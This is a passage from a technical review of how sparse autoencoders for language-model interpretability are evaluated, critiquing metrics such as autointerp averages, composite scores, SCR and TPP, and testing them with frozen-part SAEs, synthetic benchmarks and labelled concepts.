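If lower error at a given L0 brought better features, architectures designed to lower that error should also separate concepts better. Minegishi and colleagues tested this with words that have more than one meaning. Their dataset has 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half. One pair with different meanings mentions astronauts in outer "space" and the "space" between someone's teeth.

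For each sentence, they found the latent that was most active on the shared word. Ideally, two sentences would have the same top latent when the word's meanings match and different ones when they don't. They also checked which words the latents' directions made more likely. The top latent for outer space promoted "flight" and "gravity", while the one for the gap between teeth promoted "Layout" and "occupied".

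Minegishi and colleagues summarised their results with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs that have the same top latent, and precision is the share of pairs with the same top latent that have the same meaning. ReLU SAEs had the highest F1, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK, even though researchers had developed JumpReLU and TopK to improve on ReLU's curve of error against L0. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that improving the curve may not improve the features.

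This conclusion is plausible, but F1 is questionable evidence for it. Suppose an SAE always has the same top latent for "space", whatever the word means. It gets all 556 same-meaning pairs right and all 556 different-meaning pairs wrong, so its recall is 1, its precision is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67.

Suppose a second SAE matches half of the same-meaning pairs and separates 70% of the different-meaning ones. It classifies 60% of all pairs correctly, compared with 50% for the first SAE, but its recall of 0.50 and precision of 0.62 give an F1 of only 0.56. F1 therefore ranks an SAE that can't distinguish meanings at all above one that sometimes can. ReLU may have ranked first because its top latents depend more on the word than on its meaning.

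Specificity, the share of different-meaning pairs that get different latents, can lead to the opposite mistake. Minegishi and colleagues warn that an SAE with random activity gets the highest possible specificity, and they recommend looking at all the scores together.

The sparsity levels are another problem. The TopK SAEs had $k$ values of 96, 192 and 384, and GPT-2 small's activations have only 768 dimensions. The largest $k$ is half of that, far from the settings where TopK's lower error is supposed to matter. Smaller values of $k$ gave higher recall, so TopK might have done better at a normal L0. Using only the most active latent also misses cases where the second or third most active latent represents the word's meaning.

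The Matryoshka results on SAEBench and the study of word meanings are both evidence that the curve can rank methods wrongly. The Matryoshka results are stronger evidence because they come from several metrics and many SAEs.

### Average autointerp

An average autointerp score of 0.85 suggests that a typical latent is fairly easy to describe. But the average weights every sampled latent equally, even though some latents are far more active than others.

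Suppose a tenth of an SAE's latents account for half of its activity. If those latents score 0.60 and the rest score 0.90, the average is 0.87. A second SAE whose latents all score 0.85 has a lower average. But if we weight each latent by its activity, the first SAE's score drops to 0.75 and the second's stays at 0.85. Someone explaining the model's behaviour would usually prefer the second SAE, because half of what they'd read in the first comes from its lowest-scoring latents.

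Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, looked for this pattern in more than 600 SAEs. They argue that latents should serve as "atomic interpretable units", the basic items that an explanation refers to, so the most heavily used ones matter most. They define the dominance of latent $i$ on an input as its share of the total activation,

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|},$$

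and average this over inputs. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active latents made up 7.8% of the activation, and in some SAEs they made up more than 30%, although the dictionaries had thousands of latents.

They then divided each SAE's latents into four equal groups by dominance and sampled from all four. A language model wrote a description of each sampled latent, and a judge used the description to rank three texts by how strongly they activate the latent. The score is the share of rankings that put all three texts in the right order. Random guessing would get one in six right.

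The most dominant quarter of latents scored 61.8% on average and the rest scored 64.1%. The difference is small, but it appeared in about 65% of the SAEs and is very unlikely to be chance. It also persisted with longer descriptions, with different language models, and among latents that were active equally often. The last check matters because frequent latents might stand for broader concepts that are harder to describe. A separate test on synthetic SAEs, which needed no judge, also found that dominant latents were less likely to stay within one concept.

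For comparing methods, the results by architecture are more important.

| Architecture | Most dominant quarter | Second | Third | Least dominant quarter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5 | 65.2 | 67.1 | 69.9 | 65.9 |
| TopK | 59.2 | 64.4 | 64.0 | 64.6 | 63.1 |
| ReLU | 60.5 | 60.8 | 61.9 | 62.1 | 61.3 |
| Gated | 60.8 | 57.8 | 58.9 | 60.6 | 59.5 |

TopK leads Gated by 3.5 percentage points on average but trails it by 1.6 points among the most dominant latents. Among those latents, BatchTopK's lead over ReLU shrinks from 4.6 points to 1.0.

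Gated would overtake TopK overall if the most common quarter of features counted for more than about 77% of the total. This is plausible, because that quarter would account for about 92% of the activity if frequencies were as uneven as in the second synthetic experiment by Korznikov and colleagues.

The architectures had different L0 values, so it would be premature to conclude that Gated SAEs are more interpretable where it counts. The Gated and JumpReLU SAEs used default settings that gave them a high L0, and Zhang and Wang suggest that this may be why those two didn't show the same pattern as the others. The gap of 1.6 points could also be noise. The table is better evidence that averages can hide a reversal than that this reversal is real.

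An average autointerp score can also count the same content twice. In one TopK SAE, Zhang and Wang found a latent for "the" and another for possessives such as "whose". The two rarely activated together, and each would be easy to describe, so the average would count them as two interpretable latents. But their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either one tended to make the language model favour the same token, "aim". Such near-duplicates were more common among dominant latents.

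An average can also mislead because of which latents it includes. Autointerp evaluations usually leave out dead latents, so an SAE could score well with most of its dictionary unused. Gao and colleagues cite a dictionary of 34 million latents in which only 12 million were alive. They also found that the latents of an SAE with 2,048 latents and $k = 512$ were easy to explain on average. A quarter of them were active on a typical input, and a latent that is active on almost every input is trivial to describe.

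A partial solution is to report the average for each dominance group along with the share of dead latents. If a paper must use one average, it should at least state whether that average weights latents equally or by activity.

### Composite scores

Researchers with many imperfect metrics may want to average them into one score. Suppose the laboratory compares methods A and B again on a different language model, at one L0. A has an explained variance of 0.80 and a sparse-probing score of 0.72, while B has 0.76 and 0.75. A has the higher unweighted average, 0.760 to 0.755.

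But explained variance varies much more between SAEs than sparse probing does, so it has more influence on their average. A common remedy is to rescale each metric so that the worst SAE in the comparison scores 0 and the best scores 1. If explained variance ranges from 0.5 to 0.9 and sparse probing from 0.70 to 0.76, this rescaling reverses the result.

| | Explained variance, rescaled | Sparse probing, rescaled | Average |
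|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Method B | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.74 |

Both averages imply a relative value for the two metrics. A leads by 0.04 on explained variance and B leads by 0.03 on sparse probing, so B should win if a point of sparse probing is worth more than $4/3 = 1.33$ points of explained variance. The plain average weights them equally. The rescaled average makes a point of sparse probing worth $0.4/0.06 = 6.7$ points of explained variance, a ratio that depends only on the best and worst SAEs in the comparison, not on what researchers need. If the laboratory added a bad SAE with a probing score of 0.55, B's lead on the rescaled average would fall from 0.20 to 0.02, although neither A nor B had changed.

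Rescaling also magnifies noise in metrics with a narrow range, and Karvonen and colleagues say sparse probing is one of these. Chanin measured a standard deviation of 0.009 between evaluation seeds for sparse probing with one latent, which becomes 0.15 when divided by the range of 0.06. This noise alone would give the difference between the two methods' rescaled averages a standard deviation of about 0.11, so B's lead of 0.20 is less than two standard deviations. A's lead of 0.005 on the plain average is even less secure.

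Karvonen and colleagues chose not to give SAEBench an overall score. They argue that users want different things from an SAE and that the metrics differ in scale and noise, so any combination would need "arbitrary weighting choices that could obscure important trade-offs".

This is a good argument against an official score for everyone, but a weaker one against weights in general. When Karvonen and colleagues announced the benchmark, one use they suggested was selecting the best SAE for a particular task. A researcher who selects B over A based on these two metrics has decided, whether or not they realize it, that a point of sparse probing is worth more than 1.33 points of explained variance. A researcher who refuses to combine the metrics still makes that decision, but others will find it harder to question.

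It seems better to state the weights openly and let readers change them. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) describes a benchmark of this kind. It measures each model on several criteria, and users supply the weights they want for comparing models. A paper can do something similar without choosing any weights. If the weight on sparse probing is $w$ and the weight on explained variance is $1 - w$, B wins when

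$$0.03\,w > 0.04\,(1 - w),$$

which means $w > 0.57$. Reporting that B is better for anyone who puts more than 57% of the weight on sparse probing is as short as reporting an overall score, and it gives the reader the trade-off instead of hiding it. Hypervolume also depends on weights, but its reference point makes them harder to see.

Some preferences can't be expressed as a weighted average. Suppose three SAEs score (0.80, 0.70), (0.70, 0.80) and (0.74, 0.74) on two metrics. The third never has the highest weighted average, because at least one of the others always averages 0.75 or more. But it is the only choice for a researcher who needs at least 0.72 on both metrics. Minimum requirements are as easy to state openly as weights, and often easier to justify.

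### Rankings across many metrics

Language model benchmarks that combine many tasks have the same problems. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, distinguish benchmarks that average scores from those that use only how models rank on each task. Using rankings removes the problem of differences in scale between tasks, but which of two models places higher can then depend on a third model.

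In one example, three models, here called X, Y and Z, are ranked on each of nine tasks. A model earns a win each time it beats another model on a task. Adding a fourth model, W, does not change the order of the first three on any task.

| Number of tasks | Order before, best first | Order after, best first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z | X, Y, W, Z |
| 3 | Y, Z, X | Y, W, Z, X |
| 2 | Z, X, Y | Z, X, Y, W |

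Before W is added, X and Y tie with 10 wins each and Z has 7. Afterwards, Y has 19, X has 16 and Z has 9. (The paper's figures give X one more win, which doesn't affect the order.) Y gains more than X because it beats W on all nine tasks, while X beats W on only six. An SAE paper that ranks methods by average rank or win rate could therefore change the order of the top two by adding a weak baseline.

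Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result from the theory of voting, implies that no cleverer way of combining rankings can always avoid this. With at least three models and every combination of rankings possible, no rule satisfies all of these conditions:

- No single task decides the result regardless of the others.
- If every task ranks X above Y, so does the final ranking.
- The order of X and Y depends only on how the tasks rank those two.

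The theorem doesn't cover averages of scores, so Zhang and Hardt tested those by experiment. They replaced some of the correct labels in each task with random ones. Randomising half the labels halves the expected differences between models but doesn't change the models' order on that task, so it is equivalent to giving the task less weight. They used an optimisation algorithm to search for the mix of label noise that changed the overall ranking most.

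One study of the OpenLLM leaderboard, with 100 models and six tasks, searched for the changes in task weight that would most disrupt the ranking. It kept at least half of the labels in every task, so no task's weight relative to another could change by more than a factor of two. One model still moved about 45% of the way through the ranking. This was the worst case the search found, so most changes of weight would disrupt the ranking less.

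The more a benchmark's tasks disagreed, the more its overall ranking could change, with a correlation of 0.96 for benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 for those that use rankings. A benchmark whose tasks all agree would be perfectly stable but no more informative than a single task. SAEBench's metrics are deliberately diverse, so an overall ranking based on them would probably be unstable.

Comparing each pair of models by a vote among the metrics keeps other models from affecting the result, but the results for different pairs can contradict each other. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the formal logic questions in a language model benchmark.

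| Metric | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Time | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Length of output | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three metrics, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. Whichever model is ranked first, another beats it on most of the metrics. Gordienko and colleagues searched through sets of three metrics and found cycles like this in 51 of the benchmark's 57 subjects.

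They also point out that real metrics don't produce every possible combination of rankings, so Arrow's theorem may not apply. Majority votes are consistent if the rankings are single-peaked, which means we can arrange the models in a line so that each metric ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. In 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they tested, the rankings were single-peaked for all 57 subjects.

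SAEs trained with one method at different L0 values may nearly meet this condition. Karvonen and colleagues found that autointerp scores tend to be best at a low L0, sparse probing and SCR at a moderate one, and loss recovered, absorption, TPP and RAVEL at a high one. If each metric gets steadily worse on both sides of its best L0, majority voting among the metrics can't produce a cycle, and the winner is the median of their best L0 values.

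With these seven metrics, the median is the fourth, which favors a high L0. Without TPP and RAVEL, the median of the remaining five favors a moderate L0. Each vote is consistent, but the winner depends on which metrics the benchmark includes. This is true even with only two methods, where cycles are impossible and no third method can affect the result.

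## Testing the metrics against known answers

A new method could beat an old one on every metric in a benchmark, with enough training seeds to rule out luck, and still produce a worse dictionary, because every metric is a proxy. Nobody has a list of a language model's concepts to check the metrics against. But researchers can test a metric where they have good reason to believe one SAE is better than another. They can damage an SAE on purpose, train SAEs on artificial data with known features, follow an SAE's scores as it trains, or use concepts that people have labelled.

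### SAEs with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues fixed part of an SAE at random values and trained the rest as usual. They did this in three ways.

- In a frozen decoder, the directions keep their random starting values, while the encoder learns when to activate each latent.
- In a frozen encoder, the encoder's weights stay random, and training adjusts only the activation threshold and the decoder.
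- In a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

If a metric measures how well an SAE has learned features, a fully trained SAE should beat all three by a wide margin. The headline results were much closer. The trained SAEs scored 0.90 on autointerp, compared with 0.87 for the frozen ones, 0.72 compared with 0.69 on sparse probing with one latent, and 0.72 compared with 0.73 on RAVEL.

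No single frozen SAE got all of those scores, though. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three training seeds.

| Metric | Trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.849 | 0.723 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
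| RAVEL | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder nearly matches the trained SAE on single-latent probing but is far behind on RAVEL, and the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. The trained SAE dominates the frozen-decoder and frozen-encoder versions. It trails the soft-frozen version only on RAVEL, by 0.008, where the standard deviation between seeds is about 0.04.

The small gaps are still a problem for anyone comparing methods. A lead of 0.03 on single-latent probing would look respectable in a paper on a new architecture, but here it separates learned directions from random ones. (The random directions do contain some information about the model, since Korznikov and colleagues drew them to match the covariance of real activations.)

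Some of the near-matches may also be less close than they look. Across two language models and three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on single-latent probing and RAVEL. With three seeds, a non-significant result doesn't rule out a large gap. For the frozen decoder in the table, the probing gap is 0.029, but its one-sided 95% upper bound is about 0.07.

RAVEL has a separate weakness on Llama 3 8B. One frozen-decoder design failed to train on that model. It explained none of the variance, and its probing accuracy was exactly 50%, which is chance. It still scored 0.485 on RAVEL, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. An edit that changes nothing would fail on every target fact and preserve all the others, for an average of 0.5, so scores this close to 0.5 are weak evidence of an SAE's quality.

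### How random is a soft-frozen decoder?

Korznikov and colleagues argue that a soft-frozen decoder can't learn real features because its latents must stay close to their random starting directions. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and the chance that any of 73,728 random directions starts with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to a given true feature is below $10^{-315}$, so practically no latent can reach a true feature.

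But a latent can still move much of the way toward a true feature. Suppose it starts at $\mathbf{d}_0$, perpendicular to the feature $\mathbf{y}$. The direction $0.8\,\mathbf{d}_0 + 0.6\,\mathbf{y}$ has length one, satisfies the constraint, and has a similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions with 2,304 entries typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a latent that reached 0.6 would have learned a lot.

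Korznikov and colleagues' own test of stricter limits fits this explanation. With a limit of 0.95, the learned part of each direction can be at most $\sqrt{1 - 0.95^2} = 0.31$. The SAE with this limit explained 0.691 of the variance and scored 0.681 on RAVEL, while a completely frozen decoder with the same kind of starting directions got 0.430 and 0.562. So a small learned part closed 62% of the gap to the trained SAE in explained variance and 75% of the gap on RAVEL. Korznikov and colleagues instead take the high RAVEL score under a strict limit as a sign that the metric is insensitive. The SAEs with a completely frozen decoder are better evidence for that view, because their decoder directions could not move towards a feature, although their encoders still learned.

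### Weak metrics or failed SAEs?

Similar scores for trained and frozen SAEs could mean that training achieves little or that the metrics miss what it achieves. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves, and most of the evidence supports that interpretation.

Autointerp and sparse probing don't use the decoder, so Chanin's shuffled decoder, described earlier, left both scores unchanged. Freezing the decoder is also unlikely to make either score collapse, because the encoder still trains. Freezing the encoder lowered autointerp scores far more, leaving only about 30% of latents above 0.7. The autointerp results come from a single run with 200 latents per SAE, so small differences between them mean little.

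About half the latents in the GPT-2 SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained were stable across seeds, which is further evidence that SAEs learn something. If trained SAEs mostly relied on directions near their random starting points, SAEs trained from different starting weights would share almost no latents. Those were smaller SAEs on a smaller model, so this doesn't prove the same for Gemma.

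A completely random SAE shows how high a score can be without any training. Chanin's random SAE scored 0.744 on sparse probing with five latents, and the real SAE with the same L0 scored 0.858. Guessing scores 0.5, so the random SAE achieved about two-thirds of the real SAE's advantage over chance. This is possible because, among 16,384 random latents, a few will happen to separate French text from English. But on RAVEL, SCR and TPP, the random SAE did about as badly as the one with the shuffled decoder.

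Another control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. Korznikov and colleagues cite *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) as showing that SAEs find features even in models that have learned nothing. This can happen because a random transformer's activations still depend on the real text it receives. A latent that is active on "the" would be easy to describe, but the description would be about English and not about anything the model had learned. Autointerp can't distinguish such a latent from one that reflects something the model learned. Stability may do better, because in the experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues the share of stable latents fell sharply when GPT-2's weights were random.

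Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen versions of a new architecture on the same data and reporting the gap for each metric. The frozen versions could also help explain a lead. If B beat A by 0.03 at an L0 of 20 and still beat it by 0.03 when both decoders were frozen, the lead would probably come from B's encoder or sparsity rule rather than from better decoder directions.

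### Sixteen thousand known features

In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take the opposite approach and write the dictionary themselves. It has 16,384 features, each a random direction in 768 dimensions. Their program builds each artificial activation in four steps.

1. It draws which features are present. Common features are far more likely than rare ones, and some features tend to occur together.
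2. It enforces a hierarchy. Of the features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, in which a feature can be present only if its parent is, and features with the same parent exclude one another. This imitates concepts like "dog" and "golden retriever".
3. It gives each remaining feature a random strength.
4. It multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results, plus a constant offset.

An activation contains 34 features on average. The feature directions overlap because there are so many of them in so few dimensions, and each has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has concepts. Training one takes 15 to 20 minutes on an H100.

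The benchmark has two main scores for recovery. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) tests the decoder. It is the average cosine similarity between latents and true features, matched one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. The F1 score tests the encoder by treating each latent as a detector for the feature it resembles most.

A latent can do well on similarity and badly on F1. Suppose its direction is exactly right and its feature is present in 100 of 1,000 activations, but the latent is active on those 100 and on 100 others. Its similarity and recall are both 1, but its precision is 0.5, so its F1 is only 0.67.

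The two scores also rank sparsity levels differently. In Chanin's SAEs for this benchmark, MCC rose slightly or levelled off as L0 went from 15 to 45, while F1 fell for four of five architectures. The scores can therefore disagree about which of two dictionaries is better even when all the ground-truth features are known.

### Good reconstruction from the wrong latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five architectures with five seeds at each L0. Matryoshka had the best MCC and F1, despite poor explained variance. Matching pursuit had the best explained variance but poor MCC and F1, so a researcher who chose by reconstruction error would have picked one of the worst dictionaries over the best one.

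Matching pursuit gets its low error partly by exploiting the overlap between features. Suppose a dictionary has latents for two features, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, but none for a third, $(0.8, 0.6)$, and an input contains only the third. Matching pursuit first activates $(1, 0)$ with a coefficient of 0.8, which leaves $(0, 0.6)$. It then activates $(0, 1)$ with a coefficient of 0.6, which leaves nothing. The error is zero, even though neither latent's feature is in the input. An ordinary encoder with a threshold of 0.9 would correctly activate neither latent, but its error would be 1.

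The overlaps in the benchmark are much smaller. A latent with a similarity of 0.15 to the part of the input not yet reconstructed removes only about 2% of the remaining squared error. But matching pursuit searches thousands of latents at every step, so these small reductions add up.

To test this explanation, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of entries in the activations from 1,536 down to 256. Typical overlap is inversely proportional to the square root of that number, so it would have risen from about 0.11 to 0.26. As overlap increased, explained variance fell for every architecture except matching pursuit, where it rose while MCC and F1 fell. Stronger correlations between features had a milder version of this effect on most architectures, raising explained variance and slightly lowering F1.

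The benchmark makes a strong case against choosing by reconstruction but a weaker one for Matryoshka SAEs. Two-thirds of its features belong to trees, and Matryoshka SAEs are designed to keep a general latent active alongside more specific ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried deeper trees, which contained nearly all the features, and Matryoshka SAEs again performed best. A version without trees would better test whether Matryoshka's advantage depends on them.

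On the same benchmark, Korznikov and colleagues found the worst recovery with Matryoshka and the best with TopK, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't include. Korznikov and colleagues kept the hyperparameters from their own synthetic experiment, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had added a loss term to revive dead latents in Matryoshka's smaller groups, which helped most at low L0. The recovery scores also differ because Korznikov and colleagues allowed one latent to be the best match for several true features. Each method therefore still needs to be tuned equally well, even when the true features are known.

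### Do the benchmark metrics track recovery?

Chanin used the same artificial data to test the metrics. He trained 35 SAEs, with five architectures at seven L0 values, and wrote artificial versions of three SAEBench metrics, probing, TPP and SCR. The probing tasks included predicting whether a single feature, or a combination of two or three, was present. TPP used four features with the same parent, and SCR used pairs from different trees. Autointerp requires real text and RAVEL requires a real language model, so neither could be tested on this data.

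The table gives the rank correlation between each metric and each of the two recovery scores. If a metric were unrelated to recovery, its correlation with either score over 35 independent SAEs would have a standard deviation of about 0.17.

| Metric | Setting | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 latent | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 latents | +0.49 | −0.22 |
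| Sparse probing, combinations | 16 latents | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| TPP | 10 latents zeroed | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 latents zeroed | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 latents zeroed | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR | 100 latents zeroed | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR | 500 latents zeroed | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing does best, but its scores can saturate. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE was over 99% accurate at detecting single features, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A method that raised MCC from 0.7 to 0.79 might show no improvement on that test.

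TPP failed a negative control as well. Some tasks used rare features that a 4,096-latent SAE has no room to represent, so scores on those tasks shouldn't reflect the SAE's quality. With ten latents zeroed, TPP correlated better with MCC on those features (+0.42) than on features the SAE could represent.

Chanin built the best possible SAE, whose latents had the exact directions of the 4,096 most common features and were active at exactly the right times. With ten latents zeroed, SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, although the metric otherwise looks acceptable at that setting.

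This is probably because SCR always removes a fixed number of latents. When that number is ten and a perfect SAE represents the unwanted concept with only one or two latents, the other eight or nine removals can only do harm. An SAE that spreads the concept over ten latents loses less. This would also explain why the correlation turns negative when SCR removes more latents.

SCR is also sensitive to settings that seem minor. In a test that used one task seed and also included the damaged and perfect SAEs, its correlation with MCC was 0.79 when its internal classifier was trained on batches of 16 examples and 0.54 when the batches had 64.

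Chanin also reports that SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 across three altered versions of the artificial data. This range is weaker evidence than it looks, because each version had only five trained SAEs. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of five items has a standard deviation of 0.5.

The audit's 35 SAEs differ in both architecture and L0, and MCC tends to rise with L0. A metric that also rises with L0 would therefore correlate with MCC even if it were useless for ranking two architectures at the same L0. Calculating the correlation separately at each L0 would be a stricter test, but it would require many more SAEs because the audit covers only five architectures.

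### From artificial data to language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe SynthSAEBench as a lower bound. Its data satisfies the assumption behind SAEs that concepts are directions, so they argue that an SAE that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real model.

That argument is more convincing for failures that every architecture shares than for ranking architectures, because the artificial data isn't easier than a language model in every way. Nobody knows how many concepts a language model has, how often they occur together, or how many form hierarchies, so the benchmark's settings are guesses. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this, and add that some concepts may not be single directions.

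Their own results show that one of these guesses can change which method scores best. When they made the strength of each feature vary much more from input to input, the plain L1-penalised SAE, usually among the worst, had the best MCC. Someone who believed that real concepts vary that much would choose a different architecture, and there is no measurement to show whether they do.

Synthetic data provides stronger evidence about metrics than about methods. One perfect SAE with a mediocre SCR score is enough to show that SCR can rank dictionaries wrongly. If a metric correlates well with the ground truth on synthetic data, that is only mild evidence that it works on a language model, because the correlation might depend on properties that real activations don't have.

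### Scores that fall during training

If longer training improves a dictionary, a good metric should rise as training proceeds. Chanin tested this with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at $k = 50$ and $k = 100$, scoring 28 checkpoints of each over 1.5 billion tokens of training. The reconstruction metrics, both kinds of sparse probing, autointerp and RAVEL improved throughout.

SCR and TPP scores often fell as training continued. After the first 100 million tokens, TPP with 50 or more latents zeroed fell for all four SAEs, and SCR with ten latents zeroed fell for both BatchTopK SAEs. For the BatchTopK SAE with $k = 50$, that SCR score fell by 0.065 per billion tokens, or about 0.09 over the rest of the run, which is roughly three times the smallest reliable difference that Chanin found by rescoring a single SAE.

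Chanin goes too far in saying that the declines with 500 latents imply an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. The fitted slopes leave out the start of training. His random SAE scored about zero on both metrics, at least with ten latents zeroed, so the scores must rise before they fall.

A falling score could also be accurate. As an SAE trains, it may develop specific latents that absorb parts of general ones, and SCR and TPP are supposed to penalise spreading a concept across latents in this way. We can't rule this out from the training curves alone.

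They are more convincing alongside the synthetic results. TPP with ten latents zeroed rises during training but does not correlate with MCC. With 500 zeroed, it correlates with MCC but falls during training. SCR with ten latents correlates with MCC but falls for half the SAEs, and with 500 it fails both tests. Neither metric has a setting known to pass every test, which supports Chanin's advice to avoid both. Matryoshka's large lead on SCR in SAEBench therefore deserves little weight.

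Chanin used the same training runs to measure how clearly each metric separates four deliberately different SAEs. He divided the spread between the SAEs' average scores by the random variation between saved copies of the same SAE. This ratio was 14.2 for squared error, 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes, 2.6 for RAVEL and 1.8 for autointerp. Reconstruction metrics therefore separate the SAEs most clearly, but matching pursuit can improve reconstruction scores with the wrong latents.

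### Labelled concepts and board games

Labels allow a similar check on real models, but only for concepts that people have labelled. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the outputs of the vision models CLIP and DINOv2. They used two image collections, one of birds with labelled attributes such as belly pattern and one of everyday scenes with labelled objects.

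For their first score, Klotz and colleagues look for latents that are active on the images with a given label. They allow up to three latents per label, because an SAE may split "striped belly" into one latent for stripes and one for bellies. They also subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size, because larger dictionaries get more accidental matches.

Their second score tests whether changing an attribute causes the matching latents to change. An image generator changes one attribute, such as a solid belly to a striped one, and leaves everything else alone. The "striped" latents should then turn on and the "solid" latents should turn off. If "striped" turns on in 60% of the image pairs and "solid" turns off in 50%, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score is $0.6 - (-0.5) = 1.1$ out of a possible 2.

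Both scores dropped clearly for untrained SAEs and for random activations. Three existing metrics were less reliable. One measure of monosemanticity (whether a latent responds to a single concept) barely changed on either collection, and another barely changed on the bird collection. A third metric, which measures whether images close together in the original model stay close in the SAE, was higher for the untrained SAE than for trained ones.

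The two new scores also gave conflicting results on dictionary size. For TopK SAEs on the bird images, the matching score kept improving up to 2,048 latents, while the score for response to edited images peaked early and then fell sharply. Most architectures showed a milder version of this pattern on the everyday scenes. Latents in a large dictionary can therefore match the labels without responding properly when the labelled attribute changes. Across architectures and sizes, the correlation between the two scores was positive on birds but near zero or negative on everyday scenes.

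*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* finds a similar gap in a small network that predicts the volatility implied by option prices. Five groups of concepts appeared consistently across training seeds, and simple probes could read several of them from the SAE. The paper then measures how much changing a concept's latent alters the network's forecast, compared with changing a random latent. Only the group for moneyness (how an option's strike price compares with the current market price) had a clearly larger effect than the random latents, about 4.5 times as large. An SAE can evidently contain concepts that have little effect on the network's forecasts.

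Board games provide exact labels with almost no effort, because the list of moves determines the position. A researcher can check whether a latent is active exactly when there is a knight on F3. As Chanin notes, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used Othello and chess positions this way in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*. The test is only valid to the extent that the model represents the board in the same terms as the labels. If the model instead represents "a piece that can take the queen", an SAE that correctly found this would get a lower score. Success on a few hundred board properties is also weak evidence that a method will find the vaguer concepts in ordinary language.

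### Comparison with simple probes

Labelled concepts also allow SAEs to be compared with a simpler method. In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a logistic regression probe on the raw activations for each of the 4,096 most common features. The probes' average F1 was 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. The features can therefore be read almost perfectly from the activations, and the SAEs miss some of this information. The probes had an advantage, though, because they were trained on the correct labels and the SAEs were trained without labels.

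Kantamneni and colleagues found that adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary methods didn't improve classification on real language models. They chose the methods using validation data, which matters because with hundreds of SAEs and settings to try, some SAE probe will beat the baseline on the test data by chance. When data was scarce or the classes were unbalanced, SAE probes were chosen for up to 40 of the 113 datasets, so the lack of improvement wasn't due to ignoring them.

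Readable latents should let a person see what a classifier relies on, which is harder with an ordinary probe. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on the task of detecting whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". A language model ranked the probe's eight latents by their descriptions, putting "mentions of living rooms" first and a latent for scientific equipment last. Keeping only the top latent improved performance on altered test data by 0.024, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SAEs also seemed useful for finding spurious correlations and mislabelled data, but the team got similar results with simple methods that didn't use SAEs.

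These results are about whether SAEs help with classification, and they don't rank SAE methods. B could have much better latents than A even if logistic regression beat both. But if a paper presents B's higher probing score as a practical benefit, it should also report the ordinary probe's score, because a researcher who has labels could use that probe instead. Kantamneni and colleagues don't rule out that SAEs help with other tasks. The most natural candidate is finding concepts that nobody has thought to label, but that is also where it is hardest to check whether B's dictionary is better than A's.
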